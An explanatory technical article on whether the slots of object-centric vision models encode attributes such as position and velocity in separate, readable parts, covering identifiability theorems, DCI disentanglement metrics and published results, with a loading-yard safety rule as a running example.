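# Entangled attribute codes inside the slots of object-centric models

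## What a slot contains and what an audit needs from it

An object-centric model is a neural network that represents an image or video as a set of vectors called slots, each of which should describe one object, such as a person, a car or a ball. Most networks instead summarise a scene in one long vector of numbers. The object-centric approach comes from computer vision and robotics, where researchers wanted systems that could cope with new arrangements of familiar objects. Some also expect slots to make a model easier to inspect. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan et al., 2026), a survey, calls object-centric representations more interpretable than the alternatives, and *SOLD* (Mosbach, Ewertz et al., 2024) makes the same claim for a robot-control system built on slots.

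The claim is plausible but rather vague. A slot is still a vector of unlabelled numbers. Even if we know that it describes the car, we don't know where the vector encodes the car's position, colour or speed.

### World models and the rules people write about them

This gap matters most when the network is a world model, which predicts how an environment will change, usually in response to an agent's actions. Zidan and colleagues break such a model into parts. An encoder turns the observations so far, such as camera frames, into a latent state $z_t$, a compact list of numbers. A dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and the chosen action, $p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$. A decoder, which some designs leave out, turns a latent state back into an image. A planner can apply the dynamics model repeatedly to test a course of action without acting in the real environment.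 A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, and one influential early system compressed it to 32. Those 32 numbers came to represent whatever helped the network produce good outputs during training, and nobody chose their meanings in advance.

A safety rule, on the other hand, is about people and vehicles. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose AI systems with a quantitative guarantee based on a world model, a specification (a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable) and a verifier that proves, or at least bounds, compliance. Because the specification refers to the world through the world model, the model's state has to be detailed enough to express the rule. They also ask that people be able to audit or monitor the relevant parts of the model.

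In older control engineering, a designer chooses the state variables, such as position and velocity, so a rule about velocity refers to something that exists in the model. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) points out that a learned latent state may lack a quantity that matters for safety, and this can go unnoticed.

A common workaround is to learn the rule as well. In *AnySafe* (2025), a classifier $\ell$ trained on latent states defines a failure set, $\{z : \ell(z) \le 0\}$, which the controller avoids. This expresses the rule in the latent space, but what counts as failure then depends on both the classifier and the encoder. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) state the limit as a proposition in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*. If the encoder maps two physical states to the same latent value,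 then any filter that reads only the latent value and the proposed action gives that action the same verdict in both states. If the action is safe in one state and dangerous in the other, the verdict is wrong for one of them, and a better classifier cannot fix this. They also distinguish information that the observation never contained from information that the encoder dropped. A second encoder can recover only what the first one dropped, so it cannot detect a person the camera could not see.

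### A person, a vehicle and a rule

Take a loading yard with a camera, a person and a vehicle, and the rule "no vehicle moving faster than 1 m/s is within 2 m of a person". The rule is a specification predicate, a condition that is either true or false of any given state. Write $c_i$ for the class of object $i$, $p_i$ for its position and $v_i$ for its velocity. The rule holds when there is no pair of objects $i$ and $j$ with

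$$c_i = \text{vehicle}, \quad c_j = \text{person}, \quad \lVert v_i \rVert > 1, \quad \lVert p_i - p_j \rVert \le 2.$$

So the checker needs the class of every object in the yard, the position of every person and vehicle, and the velocity of every vehicle. Positions have to be in metres on the ground, since a distance in pixels means little without the camera's geometry. If each position reading can be off by 0.25 m, the computed distance can be off by 0.5 m, so a cautious checker has to raise the alarm at 2.5 m. The rule doesn't involve colour, but a model that has to reconstruct the image will use part of its code to represent it.

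Auditing the model here means checking that its internal variables represent what the rule uses them to represent. For example, the number someone reads as the vehicle's position must follow the vehicle's position in all the conditions in which the yard operates.

An undivided latent state can also fail to record which features belong to the same object. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) illustrates this with fruit. A code that registers "red", "green", "apple" and "pear" fits a red apple beside a green pear as well as a green apple beside a red pear. In the yard, a code for "person", "vehicle", "moving" and "still" fits someone walking past a parked van, which the rule allows, but it also fits a van driving at someone standing still. Slots address this problem by keeping each object's features together.

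### How Slot Attention fills the slots

*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced Slot Attention, the best-known way of producing slots, for still images. A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, each describing a small patch, and adds a position embedding that encodes where the patch is in the image. When Locatello and colleagues removed the embedding, a version trained to predict object properties still got the categorical ones right but became clearly worse at predicting position.

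Next the method draws $K$ slots at random from a single Gaussian distribution, whose mean and variance it learns. At this point the slots hold nothing about the scene. Learned linear maps then turn each feature vector $x_i$ into a key $k(x_i)$ and each slot $s_j$ into a query $q(s_j)$ of the same length $D$, and their dot product gives a score for every combination of patch and slot. A softmax converts the scores into shares:

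$$M_{ij} = \frac{k(x_i)\cdot q(s_j)}{\sqrt{D}}, \qquad \text{attn}_{ij} = \frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} e^{M_{il}}}.$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the slots, so the shares of each patch add up to one and the slots compete for it. If a patch on the person's jacket scores 2, 0 and 0 with three slots, the first slot gets about 79% of the patch and the others get a little under 11% each. If the first score rises to 4, the first slot gets about 96% and the others drop below 2%, although their own scores are unchanged. Ordinary attention normalises over the patches instead, so one slot's score for a patch doesn't affect another slot's weight on it. Locatello and colleagues tried this variant, and it did much worse.

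Each slot then takes a weighted average of the patches, using its shares, rescaled to add up to one, as the weights. A small network called a gated recurrent unit merges this average with the slot's previous content, and another small network can refine the result. The scoring, averaging and updating then repeat with the new slots. Locatello and colleagues ran three rounds in training. A slot may still cover parts of several objects in the first round but usually covers only one by the second.

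To train without labels, the model decodes each slot separately. The decoder copies the slot vector across a grid, adds position embeddings and produces a small colour picture and a mask. A softmax across the slots turns the masks into mixing weights, and the weighted pictures add up to one image. The training loss is the mean squared difference between that image and the original.

On scenes of at most six objects from CLEVR, a collection of computer-drawn images of simple solids, the masks matched the true objects with a score of 98.8% on the adjusted Rand index, where 100% is a perfect match and 0% is chance. A simplified variant, close to the textbook clustering method of soft k-means, reached 75.5%. However, Locatello and colleagues note that the method itself does not distinguish between grouping by object, by colour or by region, and relies on the training task to favour objects. On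 a simpler set of block shapes, one training run in five divided the images into stripes.

Nothing in the procedure refers to position, class or velocity either. The loss compares pixels, so a slot vector only has to let the decoder reconstruct the right patch of the image. Velocity isn't available because the input is a single still image. Video systems, including that of Mosbach and colleagues, initialize each frame's slots from the previous frame's. A separate network then predicts the next set of slots from past slots and actions, which makes the set of slots the latent state of a world model.

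The order of the slots is arbitrary. They all start from one distribution and pass through the same weights, so reordering them at the start only reorders the output, and the person may be in slot 2 on one run and slot 5 on the next. The shared weights also give the slots a common format, because the decoder draws a given vector the same way whichever slot it came from. An auditor would like a slightly stronger property, slot symmetry, which means that the same part of the vector carries the same attribute in every slot. Shared weights mostly provide this. If part of slot 2 holds the person's position, the same part of slot 5 will hold it when the person is there. But the encoder and decoder can still use one layout for people and another for vehicles.

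### Three questions inside "interpretable slots"

Someone who calls slots interpretable may mean that each object has its own slot, that the object's attributes (human-named properties such as position, shape, colour or velocity) sit in separate parts of that slot, or that those parts are named, so a reader knows which one is position. Applying the yard rule requires checking all three, and evidence for one does little to establish the others.

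The 98.8% on CLEVR measures only whether objects have their own slots. Most of the evidence from robotics is also limited to this. Mosbach and colleagues support their claim of interpretability with pictures of attention weights, which show what the controller draws on when it chooses an action. Slots clearly helped their robot, which averaged 74.6% success on tasks where it had to find the object whose colour differed from the rest. DreamerV3, a leading world-model agent with an undivided state, averaged 33.1%. But a controller can benefit from slots even if no person could read their contents.

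Three terms describe possible problems inside a slot. A code is distributed when an attribute is spread over many coordinates of the vector and a coordinate carries several attributes. A slot is entangled when its attributes are not in separate parts, so any claim of entanglement must specify what counts as a part. A slot is unlabelled when nothing in the model indicates which part stands for which attribute. None of these properties is necessarily a fault. Greff and colleagues want object representations to be separate from one another but distributed internally, because they credit distributed codes with helping networks to generalise.

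Even if a model stored the vehicle's position in two coordinates used for nothing else, those coordinates would be unlabelled until someone tested them. Separate parts of a code also may not correspond to anything people have a word for. Some methods push the parts to be statistically independent, but *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026) objects that human concepts often depend on each other, as "apple" and "red" do.

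### What counts as separate

A small made-up example shows how much depends on what "part" means. Suppose an object moves along a line with position $x$ and velocity $v$, and its slot has only two coordinates.

If the slot is $(x, v)$, each attribute has its own coordinate, and anyone who knows the layout can read the attributes off. Some designs aim for a looser version, in which each attribute has its own block, or group of coordinates.

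If the slot is $(x+v,\ v)$, the first coordinate mixes position and velocity, but subtracting the second coordinate from the first still gives $x$. Moving the object by one metre always adds $(1, 0)$ to the slot, and speeding it up by 1 m/s always adds $(1, 1)$, whatever its initial position and velocity. This slot is entangled by coordinate but separate by linear direction. A delta direction is the difference between two slots whose objects differ in only one attribute. *LinSlot* (Gandhi, Giri and colleagues, 2026) assumes that these directions are the same for all objects. It treats a slot as a sum of contributions, one per attribute, so adding the red-to-blue direction to the slot of any red object should turn it blue. The direction for reading an attribute can differ from the direction for changing it. In the example, one reads $x$ with the weights $(1, -1)$, but adding $(1, -1)$ to the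 slot moves the object by two metres and also reduces its velocity by 1 m/s.

Now suppose the slot holds $r$ and $\theta$, where $x = r\cos\theta$ and $v = r\sin\theta$. Both attributes can still be decoded in full, but no weighted sum of the two coordinates gives $x$, and the change in the slot that corresponds to one metre depends on the object's initial position and velocity.

Researchers use probes to find out which case they are in. A probe is a small model trained on labelled examples to predict an attribute from a slot. If a linear probe succeeds, a direction for reading the attribute exists, and if only a nonlinear probe succeeds, the slot still contains the information in some form. DCI scores, the usual measure of how well a code separates attributes, also start from probes. *GLASS* (2024), a slot model for photographs, used two single-layer linear probes, one for class and one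 for position. The positions were image coordinates scaled from 0 to 1, so using them in the yard would require a further step to convert them to metres.

Evaluating the rule does not require a separate coordinate for each attribute, since an accurate nonlinear probe does as well. But the probe is another learned component that someone has to vouch for, and it can succeed for the wrong reason. If every vehicle in the labelled examples stays on the roadway, a probe for class can score well by reading position. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for such components in their scale from 0 to 7, which ranks specifications by how much safety they would give if they worked. A logical formula that uses neural networks to tie human concepts to physical states is at level 4, and specifications whose every part people have audited are at level 5.

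Slots come in random order, so they have to be matched to real objects before anyone can train or score a probe. *Inductive Biases for Object-Centric Representations in the Presence of Complex Textures* (2022) explains two ways to do this slot matching. Loss matching computes the probe's error for every combination of slot and object, then uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the smallest total error. Early in training, poor predictions produce poor pairings, and the method relies on both improving together. It also tends to inflate the probe's scores, because it picks the pairing with the lowest error. Mask matching pairs slots with objects by comparing the model's masks with the true outlines, and it fails when the model splits objects into pieces.

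Either way, the matching relies on true labels or outlines, which exist for a test set but not for the yard in daily operation. There the checker has only the slots. It has to read the class from each one and decide whether the slot holds an object at all, since surplus slots contain only background. If the model splits a van over two slots, the checker may pass it to the rule as two vehicles or as none.

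## Why training does not sort attributes inside a slot

Slot Attention's loss compares only pixels, so an encoder could write the same attributes in a different code without raising the loss, as long as the decoder could read it. Minimizing the loss therefore does not push the encoder to put position in one part of the slot and size in another.

### One object in three codes

Suppose objects differ only in horizontal position $a$ and size $b$. The two vary independently, and we scale them so that each has mean 0 and variance 1. The tidy slot is $(a, b)$. Another model might store

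$$s_1 = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}, \qquad s_2 = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}.$$

This rotates the plane of possible slots by 45 degrees and flips it, though the flip makes no difference here. An object with $a = 2$ and $b = 0$ gets the slot $(1.41, 1.41)$. The same formulas reverse the change, since $a = (s_1+s_2)/\sqrt2$ and $b = (s_1-s_2)/\sqrt2$. The decoder doesn't need an extra step for this, because it begins with learned linear operations and the reverse change can merge into their weights.

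The reconstruction is therefore identical. More generally, take an encoder $E$, a decoder $D$ and any invertible function $h$ on slots. If the encoder applies $h$ at the end and the decoder reverses it at the start, the output for an image $x$ is

$$D\big(h^{-1}(h(E(x)))\big) = D(E(x)).$$

A linear probe with weights $(1/\sqrt2,\ 1/\sqrt2)$ recovers $a$ from the rotated slot without error, but the individual coordinates still entangle position and size. The first coordinate, $s_1$, correlates equally with both, and the best linear prediction of $a$ from $s_1$ alone explains only half of the variance of $a$.

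A nonlinear change of code can make the linear probe fail too. One such change rotates each point $(s_1, s_2)$ about the origin by $s_1^2 + s_2^2$ radians, so points further out turn more. The rotation preserves each point's distance from the origin, so a decoder can compute the angle from the new point and undo the rotation. If the decoder is flexible enough to do that, the loss is again unchanged. But for normally distributed $a$ and $b$, the best linear probe explains only 4% of the variance of $a$, down from 100%. A nonlinear probe that reverses the rotation still recovers $a$ exactly.

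In the normal case, each of the three codes also has two independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, so adding a reward for independent coordinates to the training loss would not favour the tidy code over the twisted one.

### The impossibility theorem

Distributions less symmetric than the normal have this problem too. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves this for any latent vector $z$ that has at least two coordinates and a density that is a product, $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$, which means that the coordinates are independent. For every such vector, there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, even though every coordinate of $f(z)$ depends on every coordinate of $z$ (all the partial derivatives are nonzero almost everywhere).

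One process can render images from $z$, and another can render them from $f(z)$ by first inverting $f$. Both produce the same distribution of images, so a learning method trained only on images cannot distinguish the two processes, however many images it has. Its code must therefore be entangled, coordinate by coordinate, with the latents of at least one of them.

When applied to the attributes of a single object, the theorem allows all of them to be mixed together. The proof assumes that the attributes are independent, but Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones. They conclude that a method needs inductive biases (built-in assumptions that favour some solutions over others) that suit both the data and the model.

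### Why the theorems about objects stop at the slot

Slot models do contain assumptions of this kind, and under the right conditions these are enough to separate objects. Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) first proved this in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*. They suppose that an unknown function $f$ renders each scene from $K$ true slots $z_1, \dots, z_K$, one per object. The function must be a diffeomorphism, meaning that it is smooth and has a smooth inverse, and it must meet two further conditions.

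They call the first one compositionality. Each pixel may depend on at most one slot, so for pixel $n$ the derivative $\partial f_n / \partial z_k$ is nonzero for at most one $k$. The second, irreducibility, stops a slot from containing two things that we would count as separate objects. Write $J_S$ for the matrix of derivatives of the pixels in a set $S$ with respect to the latents. However we divide an object's pixels into two groups $S_1$ and $S_2$, we must find

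$$\operatorname{rank}(J_{S_1 \cup S_2}) < \operatorname{rank}(J_{S_1}) + \operatorname{rank}(J_{S_2}).$$

Drawing the two groups jointly takes less information than drawing them separately. A car meets this condition because the position of its front half largely determines the position of its rear half.

If the learned model is also a diffeomorphism, with a compositional decoder and the same total number of latent coordinates as the true process, then each learned slot describes exactly one object. The proof is by contradiction. If a slot held everything needed to draw parts of two objects, too few coordinates would remain for the rest of the scene. If it held less than that, some pixel would have to depend on two slots. The theorem holds even if objects and their attributes are statistically dependent, provided every combination of latent values is possible.

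The order of the slots remains free, and so does a function $h_k$ for each slot. The learned slot for object $k$ is $h_k(z_k)$, where $h_k$ can be any diffeomorphism, including the rotation and the twist. Brady and colleagues also measure success by fitting nonlinear models between learned and true slots, which ignores this freedom. The twisted code can therefore still get a perfect score.

The argument for objects doesn't extend directly to attributes, because it relies on different objects controlling different pixels, and the position and size of one car control the same pixels. Irreducibility even requires an object's pixels to share information. Brady and colleagues leave individual attributes to future work and note that compositionality would need adjusting, since attributes interact when an image is drawn.

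Later theorems relax the rule about pixels. In *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (2023), the decoder is a sum of separate functions, one for each group of latent coordinates. If these functions are sufficiently nonlinear and the model reconstructs the images exactly, it recovers the groups, again only up to their order and a transformation within each one. This result rarely applies when each attribute has its own group, because images are rarely a sum of one function per attribute. Suppose an object with brightness $c$ and position $p$ contributes $c \cdot m_n(p)$ to pixel $n$, where $m_n$ is the share of the pixel that it covers. This product cannot be written as a function of brightness plus a function of position.

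*Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) extends the guarantee to combinations of objects that never occurred in training. That is useful for a loading yard, where new combinations are common, but it doesn't help anyone find which part of a slot encodes an object's position.

*Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) unifies the earlier results about objects under the principle that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. The paper measures complexity with derivatives, and its proof covers three levels of interaction between slots. At the lowest level, two slots never affect the same pixel. At the second, they can affect the same pixel, but every second derivative involving both slots must be zero, which gives the additive case. At the third, these second derivatives may be nonzero,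 but every third derivative involving both slots must be zero.

The brightness $c$ and position $p$ of one object interact more strongly than these conditions allow between slots. Differentiating $c \cdot m_n(p)$ once by $c$ and twice by $p$ gives $m_n''(p)$, which is generally nonzero as an edge crosses the pixel. The principle requires this kind of interaction between two attributes in one slot, so it supports keeping brightness and position together but does not determine how to arrange them within the slot.

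Brady and colleagues also require the asymmetry to hold under any change of basis within a slot, because rotating a slot preserves its information. The rotated code is therefore acceptable by design, and the theorem's conclusion still permits any diffeomorphism inside each slot. The theorem also needs technical conditions on the independence of the renderer's derivatives and on the range of scenes in the data. A "concept" could in principle be an attribute rather than an object, but their experiments test only objects.

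### Assumptions about the slots themselves

Another way to narrow the choice is to restrict the distribution of the slots. Kori, Locatello and colleagues (2024), in *Identifiable Object-Centric Representation Learning via Probabilistic Slot Attention*, replace each slot with a Gaussian distribution. Across all the training images, these Gaussians combine into a weighted sum, called a Gaussian mixture, which serves as the prior distribution for slots. The decoder has to be piecewise affine, meaning it divides the slot space into regions and applies a linear map plus an offset in each. It also has to be weakly injective, which is roughly a relaxed form of one-to-one. Decoders built with LeakyReLU, a common piecewise-linear activation function, can satisfy these conditions, and they don't have to render each slot separately.

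Under these assumptions, any two models that produce the same distribution of images have slots that differ only by

$$S^{(1)} = P\,(S^{(2)} H + c),$$

where each row of $S$ is a slot, $P$ reorders the rows, $H$ is a matrix acting on the coordinates, and $c$ is an offset. The result leaves $H$ and $c$ free. This is much less freedom than a diffeomorphism, and it rules out the twist as a difference between two such models, but it still permits the rotation. Even in the best case, therefore, the theorem fixes attributes as linear directions and does not assign them to coordinates.

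That best case has two limits. The theorem relates one model's slots to another's, so the slots are linear in the human-named attributes only if those attributes fit the assumed process. The theorem also requires the image distributions to match exactly. A piecewise affine decoder with enough regions can reverse the twist arbitrarily well, so a twisted model can come arbitrarily close to the same distribution.

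Kori and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial two-dimensional data with five kinds of "object", three of which appeared in each example. Over five training runs, the learned distributions were rotated, shifted, skewed or flipped versions of each other. On CLEVR, where they had no true attribute values to compare with, they matched the slots from different runs, fitted the best affine map between them and measured the correlation after mapping. It averaged 0.56 for ordinary Slot Attention and 0.66 for their best version with a comparable decoder. So on images, separate runs agree only partly even after this correction, and probes will probably need to be fitted again whenever a model is retrained.

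Two successors build on Gaussian mixtures. *Identifiable Object Representations under Spatial Ambiguities* uses them to combine several views of a scene in which objects hide one another, a case Kori and colleagues left out. Its guarantee concerns object representations and does not cover where the attributes sit.

*Identifiability of Potentially Degenerate Gaussian Mixture Models With Piecewise Affine Mixing* goes further and identifies the individual coordinates of a code up to order and scale, although it isn't specifically about slots. It does this by adding sparsity regularisation, which favours codes that use few coordinates at a time. In the two-attribute example, this could help if some objects all have the average size. Then $b = 0$ for those objects, and the tidy code $(a, b)$ uses one coordinate where the rotated code uses two. If every attribute varied in every group of objects,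 the two codes would not differ in this way.

Gandhi and colleagues also use mixtures. They identify blocks up to translation and order when the slots are held fixed and each slot is a sum of attribute contributions. Another approach is to supply information that ordinary images lack, such as pairs of scenes that differ in only a few attributes.

### What a variational prior adds

Some earlier slot models have a training loss that does depend on the code. MONet, IODINE and GENESIS, all from 2019, use the methods of the variational autoencoder, or VAE. In a standard VAE the encoder gives each coordinate a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the decoder receives a random draw from that distribution. The loss adds a penalty for moving away from a fixed prior, usually a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For one coordinate the penalty, known as the Kullback–Leibler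 or KL divergence, is

$$\tfrac12\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2\right).$$

The KL penalty on a coordinate is zero when $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$ for every image, in which case the coordinate carries no information. If a coordinate has an overall variance of 1 and records an attribute with noise of $\sigma = 0.1$, it adds about 2.3 nats to the penalty on average (a nat is a unit of information, equal to about 1.44 bits). The model uses a coordinate only where it improves the reconstruction enough to offset this penalty, so surplus coordinates tend to carry no information.

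Plain Slot Attention has no such penalty. In their 2023 image experiments, Brady and colleagues gave each slot 16 coordinates for objects with five attributes, which breaks the theorem's assumption of equal dimensions. A pure reconstruction loss does not prevent those five attributes from spreading over all 16 coordinates. The slots also appeared to use the extra coordinates to store information about other objects, which the decoder apparently did not use. *Interaction Asymmetry* therefore includes a KL penalty, which softly limits capacity when the true number of attributes is unknown. Removing the penalty made the separation of objects worse.

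A code with few active coordinates can still mix attributes. The rotated code uses two coordinates, just like the tidy one. But the penalty can favour the tidy code indirectly, because the encoder adds noise to each coordinate separately. Suppose the best noise levels are 0.1 for position and 0.5 for size, since a small error in position spoils more pixels. In the rotated code, noise in either coordinate blurs both attributes, so the encoder has to keep the noise in both fairly low, at about 0.14. If the decoder responds roughly linearly to small noise, and position and size change the image in unrelated ways, the total loss is about 0.96 nats per object higher than with the tidy code.

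This advantage disappears when two attributes need equal precision, as horizontal and vertical position often do. It also depends on how changes affect the pixels, so the coordinates it favours may not match the attributes people name. If making an object bigger and moving it closer to the camera alter nearly the same pixels, the most efficient code may combine size and distance.

The evidence on how well such pressure works comes from models with a single latent vector. In 2018, Locatello and colleagues trained 12,600 VAEs with six methods, each of which uses an extra term or a schedule to encourage disentanglement. They tried each method at six strengths, with 50 random starts, on seven datasets. The random start and the strength affected disentanglement more than the method did, and the researchers found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels.

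They also found that stronger penalties generally made the sampled coordinates less correlated but made the means, which researchers normally use as the representation, more correlated. One method was an exception because its loss acts directly on the means. Like researchers, an auditor would probably use the means, attaching a probe to them because they don't change from one draw to the next.

### Why a trained slot may still be orderly

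None of these theorems shows that a given trained model has a mixed code. The impossibility theorem proves that an equally good mixed code exists, but not that gradient descent would find it. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem does not account for structure in real data, and that some models may converge to the disentangled solution.

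The distribution of the attributes can rule out some alternatives. If position and size are uniformly rather than normally distributed, the rotated coordinates are no longer independent. When $s_1$ is at its maximum, both attributes must be at theirs, so $s_2$ must be zero. A method that rewarded independent coordinates would therefore reject the rotation. By the impossibility theorem, other, nonlinear mixtures would still pass this test, though they might be harder for a network to learn. Plain Slot Attention doesn't reward independence, so it cannot use this difference directly.

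The architecture also gives the coordinate axes some special status during training, because the gated recurrent unit in Slot Attention sets how much of a slot's old content to keep separately for each coordinate. A rotation that does not hurt the decoder's performance may therefore be harder for the encoder to produce. This could lead to codes aligned with the axes, but nothing in the unit links an axis to position or size.

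The three codes also differ in how much computation the decoder needs to use them. The decoder can absorb a rotation into its existing weights, but to reverse the twist it must compute a squared distance and then turn the point by an angle that may be large. If training tends to find codes that the decoder can use with little computation, strong twists should be rare and rotations common. A linear probe would then recover many attributes well from slots whose individual coordinates mean very little. Gandhi and colleagues do report some linear structure in trained slots.

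## How mixed the code in ordinary slots is

Training allows a tidy, rotated or twisted code, so finding out which one a model has learned requires measurement. Most published measurements use the DCI scores, which Cian Eastwood and Christopher Williams proposed in 2018 and which treat each coordinate as a part. They designed the scores for models with one latent vector, so applying them to slots takes extra steps.

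### The DCI scores

A researcher first trains one probe per attribute to predict that attribute from all $L$ coordinates. Each probe gives every coordinate an importance. In a linear probe, this can be the absolute value of the coordinate's weight. In a set of decision trees, it is how much the splits on that coordinate reduce the error. The importance of coordinate $i$ for attribute $j$ goes into row $i$ and column $j$ of a matrix $R$.

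Disentanglement comes from the rows. With $F$ attributes, coordinate $i$ gets the score

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{F} P_{ij}\log_F P_{ij}, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_k R_{ik}}.$$

The sum is minus the entropy of the row, and taking the logarithm in base $F$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. A coordinate that matters for only one attribute scores 1, and one that matters equally for all of them scores 0. The overall score is the average of the $D_i$, with each coordinate weighted by its total importance. Completeness comes from the columns in the same way:

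$$C_j = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{L} Q_{ij}\log_L Q_{ij}, \qquad Q_{ij} = \frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_k R_{kj}}.$$

Completeness is 1 for an attribute whose probe relies on a single coordinate. Informativeness, the third score, measures how well the probes predict the attributes.

In the rotated code from the previous section, the linear probe for $a$ has weights $(1/\sqrt2,\ 1/\sqrt2)$ and the probe for $b$ has weights $(1/\sqrt2,\ -1/\sqrt2)$. All four importances are equal, so each row and column of the importance matrix is uniform, and disentanglement and completeness are both 0. The tidy code scores 1 on both, although linear probes recover $a$ and $b$ equally well from either code.

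Turning the tidy code by only 10 degrees gives weights of 0.98 and 0.17 and lowers disentanglement to 0.39. With squared weights as the importance measure, the score would be 0.80, so a DCI score means little unless one knows the probe and importance measure behind it. The slot evaluations below use decision trees. A tree compares one coordinate at a time with a threshold, so it needs many splits to approximate a slanted direction. On the rotated code, it would still divide its importance evenly, but it would predict less precisely than a linear probe.

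Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, construct two cases in which the disentanglement score misleads. In the first, with 11 attributes and 11 coordinates, each coordinate has 80% of its importance on its own attribute and 2% on each of the other ten. This code scores only 0.6 because entropy gives a lot of weight to many small leftovers, although most people would call the code nearly clean. In the second case, one coordinate captures its attribute well and the other captures hardly anything, but the code scores 0.957 because the weak coordinate has little weight in the average. Informativeness would reveal the gap if researchers reported it for each attribute.

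High disentanglement doesn't guarantee completeness. Sepliarskaia and colleagues describe a code that represents a rectangle of length $x$ and width $y$ with four coordinates, $x$, $x^2$, $y$ and $y^3$. Each coordinate depends on only one attribute, so disentanglement is 1. If the probes rely equally on both coordinates for each attribute, completeness is $1 - \log_4 2 = 0.5$. Completeness also depends on the size of the slot. An attribute spread evenly over four coordinates scores 0.50 in a slot of 16 coordinates and 0.67 in a slot of 64.

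### Putting the slots in order

The DCI formulas assume that each coordinate has the same role in every example, so the slots must be put in a consistent order before $R$ is computed.

Mask matching, described in the first section, can measure overlap as intersection over union, which is the number of pixels in both the slot's mask and the object's true outline divided by the number in at least one. But it keeps only the best slot for each object, whereas the importance matrix needs a value for every combination.

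In *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations*, Dang-Nhu (2021) fits a linear probe directly to the slot vectors, predicting all the attributes of all the objects from the slots in their current order. For each image, the procedure then tries every slot order and keeps the one with the smallest error. After many rounds of refitting and reordering, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, supplies the final importances. The number of orders to try per image grows from 120 with five slots to over 3.6 million with ten.

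On scenes with five slots, this procedure and mask matching chose the same order 62% of the time, against 0.83% by chance. The reordering raised IODINE's score for keeping objects apart from 32% to 70%, with no change to the model.

The alternation only works from a good starting point, so Dang-Nhu tests on groups of similar images. Within a group, an object's horizontal position takes at most five neighbouring values out of 32. Each group gets its own probe, and the published scores are averages over groups. They therefore describe the code in small neighbourhoods, where each coordinate of a curved code can seem to have its own attribute. In the code $(r, \theta)$ for position $x$ and velocity $v$, for example, an object with a large $x$ and almost no velocity has $r$ nearly equal to $x$ and $\theta$ nearly proportional to $v$.

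Dang-Nhu also scored object separation and attribute separation independently. Each row of $R$ belongs to a coordinate of a particular slot, and each column to an attribute of a particular object. Summing the entries that share a slot and an object gives a smaller table of slots against objects, whose entropies measure whether each object has its own slot. Summing the entries that share a coordinate number and an attribute, across all slots and objects, gives a table of coordinates against attributes.

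The table of coordinates against attributes also tests slot symmetry. Suppose two slots describe two objects, and slot 1 stores (colour, size) while slot 2 stores (size, colour). The ordinary DCI scores over all four coordinates are perfect, and so is the separation of objects. But once the slots are added together, each coordinate encodes colour and size equally, so attribute-level disentanglement is 0.

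### Objects come apart better than attributes

Dang-Nhu tested MONet, GENESIS and IODINE, the variational slot models from 2019. Multi-dSprites consists of flat circles, squares and hearts on a coloured background, and CLEVR6 contains the CLEVR scenes with at most six objects. One version of MONet composes the image with masks from its attention network, and the other with masks decoded from the slots. The table gives disentanglement in per cent, averaged over three training runs, with and without the KL penalty.

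| Images | Model | Objects | Attributes | Objects, no penalty | Attributes, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-dSprites | MONet, attention masks | 52 | 39 | 60 | 29 |
| Multi-dSprites | MONet, decoded masks | 75 | 59 | 69 | 35 |
| Multi-dSprites | GENESIS | 90 | 72 | 64 | 65 |
| Multi-dSprites | IODINE | 70 | 37 | 35 | 17 |
| CLEVR6 | MONet, attention masks | 46 | 22 | 40 | 13 |
| CLEVR6 | MONet, decoded masks | 47 | 21 | 40 | 13 |
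| CLEVR6 | GENESIS | 50 | 47 | 43 | 24 |

Attributes score lower than objects in 13 of the 14 comparisons. The exception is GENESIS without the penalty on Multi-dSprites, where attributes score 65% and objects 64%, a difference well within the standard errors. The two scores are also close for GENESIS with the penalty on CLEVR6.

The percentages for objects and attributes use different logarithm bases, namely the number of objects and the number of attributes. A coordinate that serves two attributes equally scores 67% when there are eight attributes, as in Multi-dSprites. A slot that serves two objects equally scores 50% when there are four objects, as in the Multi-dSprites test images. On CLEVR6, which has nine attributes and six objects, the coordinate would score 68% and the slot 61%. (Dang-Nhu prints 57% for two out of six, apparently by mistake.) The same degree of mixing therefore scores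 higher for attributes than for objects, so the true gap is probably larger than the table shows.

MONet scores 22% on CLEVR6, the same as a code in which every coordinate encoded between five and six of the nine attributes equally. GENESIS's 72% on Multi-dSprites corresponds to just under two of the eight attributes per coordinate.

Removing the KL penalty lowered the attribute score in all seven pairs, and IODINE's fell from 37% to 17%. This fits the argument in the previous section that noise on each coordinate favors the tidy code. But IODINE's probes also became much less accurate, so some of its fall may simply reflect a worse code. MONet with attention masks on Multi-dSprites is a clearer case, because its probes became more accurate without the penalty and its attribute score still fell from 39% to 29%. Dang-Nhu believes that Slot Attention's lack of this penalty may harm its disentanglement.

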